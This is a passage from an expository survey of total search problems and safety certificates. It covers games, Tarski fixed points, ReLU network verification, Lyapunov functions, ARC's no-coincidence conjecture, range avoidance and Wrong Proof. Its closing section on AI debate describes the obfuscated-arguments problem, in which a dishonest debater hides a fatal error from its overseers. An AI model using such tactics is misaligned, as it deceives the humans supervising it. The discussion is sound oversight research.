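The new theorem's bound on running time also grows as the noise gets smaller, so it is of little use for parity games. With 1,000 vertices and ten priorities, the translation into rewards gives priority 10 a reward of 10<sup>30</sup> and priority 1 a reward of −1,000. After scaling to the range from −1 to 1, the reward for priority 1 is only −10<sup>−27</sup>. Ordinary noise would hide a reward that small, and if the noise is small enough to preserve it, the bound is enormous.

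The theorem also does not extend to games with random moves. Asadi and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that strategy iteration can take more than polynomial time despite the noise, even with only one player.

### Values without strategies

If we know the value of every vertex in a discounted game, we can recover an optimal strategy immediately by choosing the move with the best sum of reward and discounted value. In a mean-payoff game, the values may not be enough. For example, at the warehouse counter, the environment can choose the depot or the ramp, and both have the value 8/3, but if it always chooses the ramp, the robot earns 6.

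Dorfman and Zwick prove that finding optimal strategies for a game whose values are known is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors. They build two new games from any given game. Every vertex has the value μ, the highest value in the original, in one and −μ in the other. They then combine the two new games so that the payoffs average out. Every vertex of the combined game has the value 0 whatever μ is, so knowing its values gives no information about the original, but its optimal strategies help to solve the original.

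Knowing an optimal strategy for one side also doesn't make it easier to find one for the other. The new polynomial-time algorithms solve all of these problems in theory. An engineer who wants to use a controller should still ask for its strategy, because a list of values may not make the strategy any easier to find.

A second number for each vertex, called its potential, is enough to show which move is best. In the warehouse, the potentials of the depot, ramp and counter can be 0, 20/3 and 40/3. Each move from the counter is scored by its reward minus the value 8/3, plus the potential of the next place. The score is 40/3 for moving to the depot and 20 for moving to the ramp. The environment minimizes this score, so it should choose the depot.

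### Tarski fixed points

The equations for a and e are also monotone, since a higher guess for one never lowers the result for the other. Tarski's theorem guarantees a fixed point for every monotone function on a grid. If we use multiples of 1/6 and start from a = 0 and e = 0, the pair (a, e) goes through

(0, 0) → (1/2, 0) → (1/2, 1/3) → (2/3, 1/3)

and then stays the same. On a very fine grid, this method may take exponentially many steps. Parity, mean-payoff and simple stochastic games all reduce to finding Tarski fixed points, as Batziou and colleagues recount, so theorists once hoped that a fast algorithm for the general problem would solve the games.

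In November 2026, Batziou and colleagues proved that the general problem has no polynomial-time algorithm if any one of several assumptions holds. For example, if repeated squaring has no shortcut and a strong form of the Fiat–Shamir assumption is true, then no algorithm can find fixed points in time M<sup>o(log M)</sup> for inputs of size M. A "weak ETH" for UEOPL implies a similar bound.

Their proof reduces UEOPL to the Tarski problem, but the reduction takes more than polynomial time. It can turn a potential with n bits into an input of size about 2<sup>√n</sup>, a blowup like the one in Rubinstein's lower bound for approximate Nash equilibria. An algorithm much faster than M<sup>log M</sup> would therefore solve UEOPL faster than is assumed possible. ChatGPT 6-Astra found the first version of the reduction, and the researchers simplified and extended it.

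The hardness proof constructs only monotone functions, so the problem is hard even when the input keeps the promise and there is no violation to find.

The theorem doesn't show that the games are hard, because the known reductions turn games into Tarski instances. Transferring the hardness to games would require a reduction in the other direction, from arbitrary Tarski instances to games. The new algorithms rule out a polynomial-time reduction of this kind unless the assumptions fail.

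The games are easier because their equations never increase distances, while a monotone function may increase them. For example, on the grid 0, 1, …, 5, the function that sends 0, 1 and 2 to 0, and 3, 4 and 5 to 5, is monotone but moves the neighbours 2 and 3 to opposite ends of the grid. When distances can grow like this, the direction for the farthest coordinate is no longer a reliable clue.

The hardness does apply to supermodular games, in which players want to raise their own actions when others raise theirs. A convoy of robots is an example if each wants to drive faster when the others do. Finding an equilibrium in which no player randomises in such a game is equivalent to finding a Tarski fixed point.

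### When both sides move at once

If a robot and a forklift choose their directions at the same moment, the robot may have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* that approximating the values of such games is in TFNP when the payoff is a long-run average or the probability of reaching a target. Earlier proofs needed a checker that could itself solve NP problems.

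The difficulty was that a nearly optimal strategy may need probabilities as small as 1/2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>, which take exponentially many digits to write out. When the payoff is a long-run average, a nearly optimal strategy may even need unlimited memory.

With discounted payoffs, the new fixed-point algorithm approximates the values in polynomial time. But using it to approximate long-run averages may require a discount factor so close to 1 that writing it down takes exponentially many digits, so the method no longer runs in polynomial time. Deciding whether the exact value reaches a given threshold is harder still. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that it is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications ends in a positive number, when that number may have exponentially many digits.

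### When the graph is too large to write down

The polynomial-time algorithms need the whole graph as input. If ten robots can each be in 50 positions, the graph needs a vertex for each of their roughly 10<sup>17</sup> joint positions.

The specification can make the graph larger still. Engineers often write specifications in linear temporal logic, which can express rules such as "every order is eventually followed by a delivery". The standard method turns the formula into an automaton that tracks which obligations are still open as events occur. For a formula of length n, this automaton may have about 2<sup>n</sup> states, and it may be nondeterministic, with the right choice of next state depending on later events. A controller can't see those events in advance, so the next step makes the automaton deterministic, which can increase its size exponentially again. A formula of length 10 could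 give 1,024 states after the first step and more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> after the second. The resulting parity game is at least as large.

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that any method for deciding whether a controller exists for such a formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Unlike the hardness results for PPAD or UEOPL, this result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

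One side still has a winning strategy in every game of this kind. But finding that strategy can't be a TFNP problem, because exhaustive search solves every TFNP problem in singly exponential time. A designer who writes the specification directly as a small parity game, like the one for the warehouse, avoids the translation but can express fewer requirements.

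## Does every safe system have a short certificate of safety, and can it be found?

Solving a parity game gives either a winning controller or a strategy for the environment that proves no controller can win. Both are short and easy to check. Most safety questions have no such guarantee. A neural network may be safe without having a short proof of safety, and even if a short proof exists, it may be infeasible to find.

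### Neural networks

In a ReLU network, each unit adds up weighted numbers from earlier units and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. We call a unit active if its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. A verifier receives a network, a range for each input and a description of the forbidden outputs. It has to determine whether any input within those ranges gives a forbidden output.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) proved that it stays NP-complete for networks with one layer. An input that gives a forbidden output is a certificate, provided its coordinates are short enough to write down. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies a proof of this, which the original argument lacked. Once we know which units are active,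 the network is linear, so linear programming can find an input whose coordinates are short fractions.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a simple reduction from SAT. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the literal ¬a has the value 1 − a. For every clause with three literals, the network does two things:

- for each literal with value v, it adds 2/3 of max(v − 1/2, 0);
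- it subtracts max(w − 1/3, 0), where w is the average of the three values.

The clause contributes 1/3 if at least one of its three literals is true, and 0 if none are. For example, if two are true and one is false, it contributes 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the output of a network for m clauses can reach m/3 if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

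Random noise makes strategy iteration fast for mean-payoff games, but Soltanalian proves that it doesn't make verification easy. If adding noise with a standard deviation of 2<sup>−11</sup>, or about 0.0005, to every weight let an exact verifier run in expected polynomial time for every original network, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm. The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. The gap between the two cases grows with the number of clauses, so the noise is very unlikely to close it.

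Verification would be a total search problem if every network had either a forbidden input or a short proof that none exists. But the reduction turns every unsatisfiable formula into a safe network, and a short proof that this network is safe would also certify that the formula is unsatisfiable. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that all safe networks have short proofs exactly when NP = coNP. If NP ≠ coNP, some safe networks have only very long proofs, whatever proof format we choose.

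### What verifiers produce

Long proofs always exist, because a verifier can split the problem into cases until every case is linear. Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes

f = max(x − y, 0), then g = max(−2f, 0),

and outputs g. The claim is that if x is between 2 and 3 and y is between −1 and 1, then g is never between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof has three cases:

1. If the first unit is inactive, then x − y ≤ 0. But x − y is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
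2. If the first unit is active and the second is inactive, the output is 0, which is less than 0.25.
3. If both are active, then −2(x − y) ≥ 0. But −2(x − y) is at most −2.

Each case ends in a contradiction between linear constraints. Farkas's lemma guarantees that we can show such a contradiction by multiplying the constraints by suitable numbers and adding them up. The list of multipliers is a certificate for the case, and checking it takes only simple arithmetic. According to *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), at most d + 1 of the multipliers have to be nonzero if there are d variables.

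The certificate for each case is therefore short, but there may be exponentially many cases. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, is a standard test for verifiers. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which allow 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, combinations of active and inactive units. Verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations by deducing from the input ranges that some units are always active or always inactive over those ranges.

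In 2022, Isac and colleagues produced proofs for 113 safe ACAS Xu queries, with 1.46 million cases in total. The checker rejected 77 of these cases, probably because of rounding errors. A slower, more precise solver then confirmed each of the 77 within 20 seconds.

The figure of 1.46 million excludes the intermediate deductions in these proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) counts both cases and deductions for proofs of the same kind, and reports an average of 302,021 per proof. Removing unnecessary deductions reduced the average to about 53,000. Before this change, the verifier ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries, even with 16 gigabytes.

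A newer verifier writes its proofs in a standard format that an independent program can check. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues describe it in *PICID* (2025) and compare it with NeuralSAT, a faster verifier whose proofs contain less detail. They obtained these results for the 180 ACAS Xu queries:

| | PICID on 16 cores | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Queries reported safe | 110 | 135 |
| Average time to reach that answer | 618 seconds | 76 seconds |
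| Proofs that passed the check | 98 | 58 |
| Average time to check a proof | 1,014 seconds | 2,816 seconds |

NeuralSAT settles more queries, but PICID gives more answers that others can confirm. The largest networks in these tests had 1,024 units. On another benchmark, PICID wrongly reported that an unsafe network was safe. The gaps in its proof marked the cases where the error could have occurred.

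The checker may also contain mistakes. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker with a machine-checked proof that it is correct, but it doesn't support some of the shortcuts that verifiers use, so it works only with small networks.

The annual competition for neural network verifiers doesn't require proofs of safety. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that a tool earns ten points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it. If it can't, the organisers accept the answer "safe". To catch faulty tools, one benchmark encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas as networks, so the organisers know the right answers in advance.

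Verifiers often run out of time even when they don't have to write proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to be robust to small changes in the image. With 1,000 seconds per query, the leading verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 queries about these classifiers. For one classifier, it failed on 14% of the queries.

### Stable systems without a simple certificate

An engineer may want to prove that a moving machine always returns to a target state. The usual certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state, somewhat like the height of a ball in a bowl. V is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit far from the target. It also falls along every path the system can take, so the system must approach the target.

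A theorem guarantees that every system with smooth equations that is stable in this sense has a Lyapunov function. A stable linear system always has a quadratic one, which we can find by solving linear equations. But for nonlinear systems, the theorem doesn't guarantee one with a simple formula.

Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo found a striking example. Its state consists of two numbers x and y, which change at the rates

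x′ = −x + xy and y′ = −y.

The target is x = y = 0, and V = ln(1 + x<sup>2</sup>) + y<sup>2</sup> is a Lyapunov function. To check this, let s = x<sup>2</sup>/(1 + x<sup>2</sup>), which is at least 0 and less than 1. Then V changes at the rate

−2(s − sy + y<sup>2</sup>) = −2((y − s/2)<sup>2</sup> + s(1 − s/4)),

which is negative everywhere except at the target.

No polynomial can do the same job. The proof in Ahmadi's thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), compares the values of a candidate at two points. The equations have an explicit solution, which *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives as

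x(t) = x<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−t</sup>e<sup>y<sub>0</sub>(1 − e<sup>−t</sup>)</sup> and y(t) = y<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−t</sup>.

If the system starts at x = y = k, it reaches x = e<sup>k−1</sup> and y = 1 at time ln k. For k = 10, it goes from (10, 10) to about (8103, 1) before it turns back toward the target. Along the way, x<sup>2</sup> + y<sup>2</sup> rises from 200 to about 66 million, while ln(1 + x<sup>2</sup>) + y<sup>2</sup> falls from about 105 to 19.

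A polynomial Lyapunov function would need a lower value at (e<sup>k−1</sup>, 1) than at (k, k) for every k above 1. Its value grows at most like a power of k at (k, k) but exponentially at (e<sup>k−1</sup>, 1), so the condition fails for large k. (If the polynomial doesn't depend on x when y = 1, we can use another value of y.) The 2018 paper shows that a ratio of two polynomials doesn't work either.

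For this system, the difficulty arises only far from the target. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites Peet's result that systems like this one have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions. Other systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function even close to the target. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives an example with equations of degree seven, and *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) gives one of degree three.

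The equations in the 2026 example are homogeneous, meaning that doubling x and y multiplies both rates of change by the same power of two. The 2018 paper on homogeneous systems proves that every stable system of this kind has a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of two polynomials. However, these polynomials may need an arbitrarily high degree, even when the number of variables and the degree of the equations are fixed.

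Engineers often choose a polynomial's degree and have a computer search for suitable coefficients. If the search fails, the system may be unstable, the degree may be too low, or there may be no polynomial of any degree that works. Allowing logarithms gives a short certificate for the system above, but the checker then has to verify inequalities that contain logarithms.

### Explanations that are not quite proofs

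Some researchers hope that a weaker kind of certificate always exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, turns this idea into a precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

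The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits so that different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2<sup>2n</sup> inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each of their outputs would end in n zeros with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>. The probability that none does is then about

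(1 − 2<sup>−n</sup>)<sup>2<sup>2n</sup></sup> ≈ e<sup>−2<sup>n</sup></sup>.

For n = 10, this is about 10<sup>−445</sup>. Some circuits still have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones.

The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time checker V that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation, such that:

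- for every circuit with property P, V accepts some explanation of polynomial length;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no explanation.

Testing a few inputs isn't enough to meet these conditions. A typical random circuit lacks property P, but detecting this by testing random inputs that end in n zeros would take about 2<sup>n</sup> tests.

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This is because, for any formula with n variables, we can build a circuit that has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The circuit takes three n-bit strings x, y and z. It leaves all the bits unchanged if x satisfies the formula, and otherwise flips the bits of z.

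The actual conjecture lets V accept some circuits without the property. ARC gives the example of circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n with no apparent pattern. About 37% of such circuits should have property P by chance. V has to accept an explanation for each of these, and the only one available may be that the first n bits stay the same. V may then accept the other 63% too, since that explanation also fits them. An accepted explanation therefore shows why property P is plausible but doesn't prove it, so an engineer who needs certainty couldn't rely on it alone.

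ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained neural network also has a surprising property, namely that it performs far better than a random one. ARC hopes to use explanations of such properties to detect unusual behaviour and estimate the risk of rare failures, even if no human can understand the explanations.

Applying the conjecture to networks requires knowing how random networks behave. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) show in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs exactly when their activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU must be shifted to meet it.

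The conjecture remains open. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by pure luck. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that ARC's research now centres on a related idea, the matching sampling principle. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes this principle as the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the system's structure can estimate it at least as well.

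### Certificates that exist but are hard to find

The no-coincidence conjecture, if true, guarantees only that an explanation exists. A certificate can be short and easy to check but still hard to find. For example, the function f(x) = 3<sup>x</sup> mod 7 used earlier gives six different values for x from 1 to 6. Suppose a controller reads a number x from 1 to 6 and does something dangerous only if f(x) = 4 and x is at most 3.

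This controller is safe, and the number 4 is a certificate of its safety. Anyone can compute f(4) = 4, and since f never takes the same value twice, no smaller x gives 4. If f uses a 600-digit prime instead of 7, the certificate has at most 600 digits and is still easy to check. But finding it requires inverting f, which nobody knows how to do quickly on an ordinary computer.

If the controller were unsafe, the same number x would prove it. Finding x is therefore in TFNP, so it is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

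### A test suite that catches every bad model

Sometimes a simple counting argument proves that nearly every candidate is a solution, but nobody knows how to certify even one. Suppose an AI model is a program of 10<sup>6</sup> bits with 2<sup>30</sup> (about a billion) possible inputs, and call a model bad if it fails on at least 1% of them. We want a list of test inputs on which every bad model fails at least once.

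A bad model passes a random test with probability at most 0.99, so it passes m independent tests with probability at most 0.99<sup>m</sup>. There are at most 2<sup>10<sup>6</sup></sup> models. The probability that any bad model passes all the tests is therefore at most

2<sup>10<sup>6</sup></sup> × 0.99<sup>m</sup>.

This drops below 1 at about 6.9 × 10<sup>7</sup> tests. With 7 × 10<sup>7</sup> tests, it is less than 10<sup>−4,500</sup>, so a random list almost certainly catches every bad model.

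If a single model is bad, 459 random tests will catch it with 99% probability. But somebody who sees those tests could build another model that passes them and fails elsewhere. The longer list works even then, because the calculation covers every model of 10<sup>6</sup> bits, including those that somebody designs after seeing the tests. The list needs about 70 tests per bit of the model, so a model of 10<sup>11</sup> bits would need about 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> tests. The list would then save work only if there were many more possible inputs than tests.

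Suppose a supplier gives us a list of tests and claims that it catches every bad model. A single bad model that passes all the tests would disprove the claim, and we could check such a model by running it on all billion inputs. To prove the claim, we would have to show that none of the 2<sup>10<sup>6</sup></sup> models is bad and still passes, and nobody knows a short proof of this.

### Range avoidance

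The test-suite problem doesn't seem to belong to TFNP because we can't check a solution quickly. It belongs to a larger class, TFΣ<sub>2</sub>, which contains total problems in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Korten (2021), in *The Hardest Explicit Construction*, defines it by two conditions:

- every input x has a short solution y;
- there is a polynomial-time test M such that y is a solution exactly when M accepts x, y and z for every string z of a given polynomial length.

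For the test suite, y is the list of tests and z is a model. M rejects if z is a bad model that passes every test in y. Checking a solution to a TFΣ<sub>2</sub> problem is a coNP problem, as Thapen points out, whereas TFNP requires a polynomial-time check. Every TFNP problem is also in TFΣ<sub>2</sub>, since M can ignore z.

The best-known problem in this class is range avoidance. Given a circuit with more output bits than input bits, we have to find a string that the circuit never outputs. For example, a circuit that turns two bits a and b into the three bits a, b and a ∧ b can output only 000, 010, 100 and 111. Any other three-bit string, such as 110, is a solution. A solution always exists because there are more possible output strings than inputs.

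*Separations above TFNP from Sherali-Adams Lower Bounds* (2026) explains that range avoidance captures many proofs by counting. In the test suite example, if a list fails to catch some bad model, we can describe the list in fewer bits than usual by naming the model and then numbering only the inputs on which the model doesn't fail. At most 99% of inputs remain, which saves about 0.0145 bits per test, or about 1,015,000 bits for the whole list. Naming the model takes only 1,000,000 bits.

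A circuit can turn these shorter descriptions back into lists. Its input is about 15,000 bits shorter than its output. It can produce every list that misses at least one bad model, so any list it can't produce catches them all.

A deterministic algorithm for range avoidance would also solve some famous problems in mathematics and computer science. A function that turns 20 bits into one bit has a table of 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 values. Circuits with million-bit descriptions can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions, so almost every function needs a larger circuit. But theorists struggle to construct specific functions that provably need large circuits. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) calls this perhaps the most notorious problem of its kind. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) lists other objects that such an algorithm would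 construct, including error-correcting codes and pseudorandom generators.

Range avoidance is trivial with randomness. If the output is 100 bits longer than the input, a random string is a solution with probability at least 1 − 2<sup>−100</sup>. But no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm exists if NP ≠ coNP and a strong form of indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Ilango, Li and Williams proved this in 2023, as *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) recounts.

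To see how these two assumptions lead to the result, suppose that a fast deterministic algorithm A always solves range avoidance. We can use it to certify that a formula φ is unsatisfiable:

1. Take a circuit that outputs 00…0 for every input. Obfuscate it using random bits and run A on the result. There are finitely many possible answers, so at least one string y comes up with probability at least 2<sup>−k</sup>, where k is the length of the output.
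2. Build a second circuit that outputs y if its input satisfies φ, and 00…0 otherwise.
3. If φ is unsatisfiable, the second circuit also always outputs 00…0. Secure obfuscation makes the two circuits so hard to tell apart that A must still answer y for some choice of the random bits.
4. If φ is satisfiable, the second circuit can output y. A is always right, so it never answers y, whatever random bits we use.

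The string y, together with random bits that lead A to answer y, is therefore a short certificate that φ is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would have such a certificate, so NP would equal coNP.

The argument fails for the algorithm that picks a random string, because that algorithm occasionally makes mistakes. Even if φ is satisfiable, someone could choose the coin tosses so that the algorithm wrongly answers y. Running an algorithm that is always right also proves that the string it finds is a solution, so a deterministic algorithm may not exist even though guessing almost always works.

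The 2025 paper also describes a result by Chen and Li that range avoidance is hard even for nondeterministic algorithms, under assumptions about learning with errors or a similar problem. A nondeterministic algorithm can use a hint to find a solution, but it must never give a wrong answer, whatever the hint, so a hint that works is a certificate. If the assumptions hold, then for any fixed format of short certificates, some circuits have no certificate for any string, even though nearly every string is a solution.

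A buyer who can't check a supplier's test suite can still draw 7 × 10<sup>7</sup> tests at random. If the supplier doesn't trust the buyer to draw them fairly, the two can agree on a public source of randomness, such as a future lottery draw, and generate the tests from it with a cryptographic hash function. The lottery numbers contain far fewer random bits than the list of tests needs, so the calculation above no longer applies exactly, and the buyer also has to assume that the hash function's outputs behave like random ones.

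## How hard is it to find a flaw that must exist?

A supplier who has no short certificate of safety may offer a long argument instead. If the premises are true but the system isn't safe, some step in the argument must be wrong.

Sometimes the wrong step is easy to find. Let a and b both equal 1, and consider this argument:

1. a = b
2. a<sup>2</sup> = ab
3. a<sup>2</sup> − b<sup>2</sup> = ab − b<sup>2</sup>
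4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
5. a + b = b

Line 5 amounts to 2 = 1, which is false. Line 3, in the middle, amounts to 0 = 0, which is true, so there must be a wrong step after it. Line 4 also amounts to 0 = 0, so the step from line 4 to line 5, which divides both sides by zero, is wrong. Halving the argument like this would find a wrong step in a chain of a billion lines after about 30 checks, but only if we can tell whether a given line is true.

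### Wrong Proof

Goldberg and Papadimitriou introduced a problem called Wrong Proof, in which the input is a circuit that describes a very long formal proof. Given a line number of n bits, the circuit outputs the statement on that line and the numbers of the earlier lines it supposedly follows from. With n = 100, the proof has about 10<sup>30</sup> lines. The last two lines contradict each other, and the task is to find a line that doesn't follow in the way the circuit specifies.

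Such a line must exist because the rules of the proof system never lead from true statements to false ones. If every line were correct, every line would be true, including the two that contradict each other. A solution is easy to check by running the circuit on the faulty line and the lines it cites, so the problem is in TFNP. Halving doesn't solve it, because even a short line, such as the statement that no two of 2<sup>100</sup> pigeons share a hole, can be hard to evaluate.

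Every problem in PPAD, PPA, PPP or PLS reduces to Wrong Proof. For PPP, we start with a circuit that assigns pigeons to a smaller number of holes, and write a proof with two halves.

One half "proves" that no two pigeons share a hole by going through every pair and stating that the two pigeons are in different holes. The only faulty lines are those for pairs that do share a hole, so any faulty line gives a solution to the original problem.

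The other half proves, correctly, that two pigeons do share a hole. It repeatedly removes the last pigeon and moves any pigeon in the highest-numbered hole to the hole that has just become free. With four pigeons and three holes, this might give:

| Pigeons left | Pigeon 1 | Pigeon 2 | Pigeon 3 | Pigeon 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | hole 3 | hole 1 | hole 1 | hole 2 |
| 3 | hole 2 | hole 1 | hole 1 | |
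| 2 | hole 1 | hole 1 | | |

At the end, two pigeons have only one hole, so they must share it. The proof then works back up the table. Pigeon 1 took pigeon 3's place in hole 1, so pigeons 2 and 3 shared that hole in the row above, and they also share it in the first row. (A slightly different rule applies if the last pigeon is in the highest-numbered hole.) The proof system lets a line define a new function in terms of an earlier one, so every line stays short even after 2<sup>100</sup> removals.

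As with any problem in TFNP, we can't reduce SAT to Wrong Proof in the same way unless NP = coNP. For any formula, we can write one half of the proof by going through all assignments and claiming that each one fails. But the other half would have to prove that the formula is satisfiable, and nobody knows how to write it for every formula.

Deciding whether a long argument described by a circuit has any faulty line is NP-complete, because a formula can be encoded as an argument that has a faulty line exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Searching for a faulty line becomes a total problem only when the argument contains an open contradiction.

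Goldberg and Papadimitriou note that earlier work in logic shows that factoring and finding a prime between n and 2n also reduce to Wrong Proof. A version of Wrong Proof based on a more powerful proof system might capture even more of TFNP. Theorists believe that no proof system is the most powerful, so no version may capture all of TFNP.

### When flaws are common

A proof with 10<sup>30</sup> lines may have only one faulty line, which checking lines at random would almost certainly miss. Other false claims fail so often that random checks expose them almost immediately.

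Suppose somebody claims to have a program C that compresses every string of n bits to n − 1 bits, and a program D that recovers the original. In the problem Lossy-Code, we are given C and D as circuits and have to find a string x with D(C(x)) ≠ x. For n = 3, let C drop the last bit, and let D turn the remaining bits a and b into a, b and a ∧ b:

| Original strings | Compressed | Recovered | Failure |
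|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 001 | 00 | 000 | 001 |
| 010, 011 | 01 | 010 | 011 |
| 100, 101 | 10 | 100 | 101 |
| 110, 111 | 11 | 111 | 110 |

Half of the eight strings fail, and no choice of C and D makes fewer fail. There are only four compressed strings, and D turns each into a single string, so at most four of the originals are recovered. In general, at least half of all n-bit strings fail, so the probability that none of twenty random strings fails is at most 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million.

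Lossy-Code is closely related to range avoidance, but its compressor C makes a solution easy to check. In *Total Search Problems in ZPP*, Fleming, Grosser and colleagues study TFZPP, the class of total search problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time. Almost all the TFZPP problems that theorists have studied reduce to Lossy-Code.

Nobody has found a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for Lossy-Code, although a standard assumption about circuit size implies that one exists. In the black-box model, some problems in TFZPP provably lie outside both PPP and PLS, so placing a problem outside these classes doesn't show that it is hard for a randomized algorithm.

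### Refuting impossible claims

Many theorems state that programs of a certain kind can't do a certain job. Given such a program, the refuter problem is to find an input on which it fails. For example, no program that ignores one of its three input bits can tell whether the number of 1s is odd. Flipping the ignored bit changes the right answer but not the output, so the program fails on exactly half of all inputs. According to *Total Search Problems in ZPP*, the refuter problems for many known limits on circuits and on communication are equivalent to Lossy-Code.

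One recent example concerns a claim about prediction. Suppose a company says that its training method finds a pattern in any data. Given a list of m strings of n bits, the method picks a position and outputs a predictor, a program of at most s bits that guesses the bit in that position from the bits before it. The company claims that the predictor is right for at least a fraction 1/2 + δ of the strings on the list. In the problem Refuter(Yao), we have to find a list for which this is false. Such a list always exists if

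(δ<sup>2</sup>/10)m ≥ s + ⌈log n⌉ + 1,

where the logarithm is to base 2 and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For δ = 0.1 and s = n = 1,000, about a million strings are enough.

This problem is connected to Lossy-Code because a good predictor would let us compress the list. If we can guess a bit correctly 60% of the time, storing it takes about 0.03 bits less on average. This saves about 29,000 bits for the whole list, while describing the position and the predictor takes only about 1,010 bits. A method that worked on every list would compress every list, which is impossible.

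*A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) turned this idea into a deterministic reduction from Refuter(Yao) to Lossy-Code. In November 2026, Korten, Li and colleagues found a reduction in the other direction in *Approximate Counting and the Provability of Combinatorial Principles*, so the two problems are equivalent.

An argument with a true conclusion can also be flawed. In resolution, a proof system with a single rule, some true statements have only extremely long proofs, so any short purported proof of one must contain an invalid step. In *Finding Bugs in Short Proofs*, Li, Li and Ren study how hard it is to find that step for an algorithm that can look up any line.

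The difficulty depends on why a short proof is impossible. When a theorem states that every proof must contain a long clause, finding the error in a purported proof without one is often PLS-complete. Other theorems set a minimum total length for the proof. A common way to prove them is to fix some variables at random, which very probably removes all the long clauses from a short proof. For these theorems, *Finding Bugs in Short Proofs* defines a class that combines Lossy-Code with PLS. Fixing variables at random helps simplify the proof, but finding the error in what remains may still take a hard local search.

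### Debates between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for humans to judge directly. One system defends an answer by splitting it into simpler claims, and a second system picks a claim to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for a human to judge. If the second system can always pick a false claim, the human needs to check only one small step of a large argument.

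The debaters can't write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version humans can follow may be far too long to produce, even when an AI system can follow a short one.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mainly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

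Factoring is a simple example. An honest debater can show that 91 is not prime without finding a factor. If 91 were prime, dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 64. A dishonest debater replies that 91 has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9, which would make it prime. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing which range contains the factor 7. For RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published, a debater who could pick the false claim in every round would find a factor after about a thousand rounds.

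Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They worry more about ordinary questions, where a dishonest debater can keep adding claims that sound relevant. Each claim would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, but has only an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. In their physics debates, neither side could find the error in such an argument without going through almost every claim.

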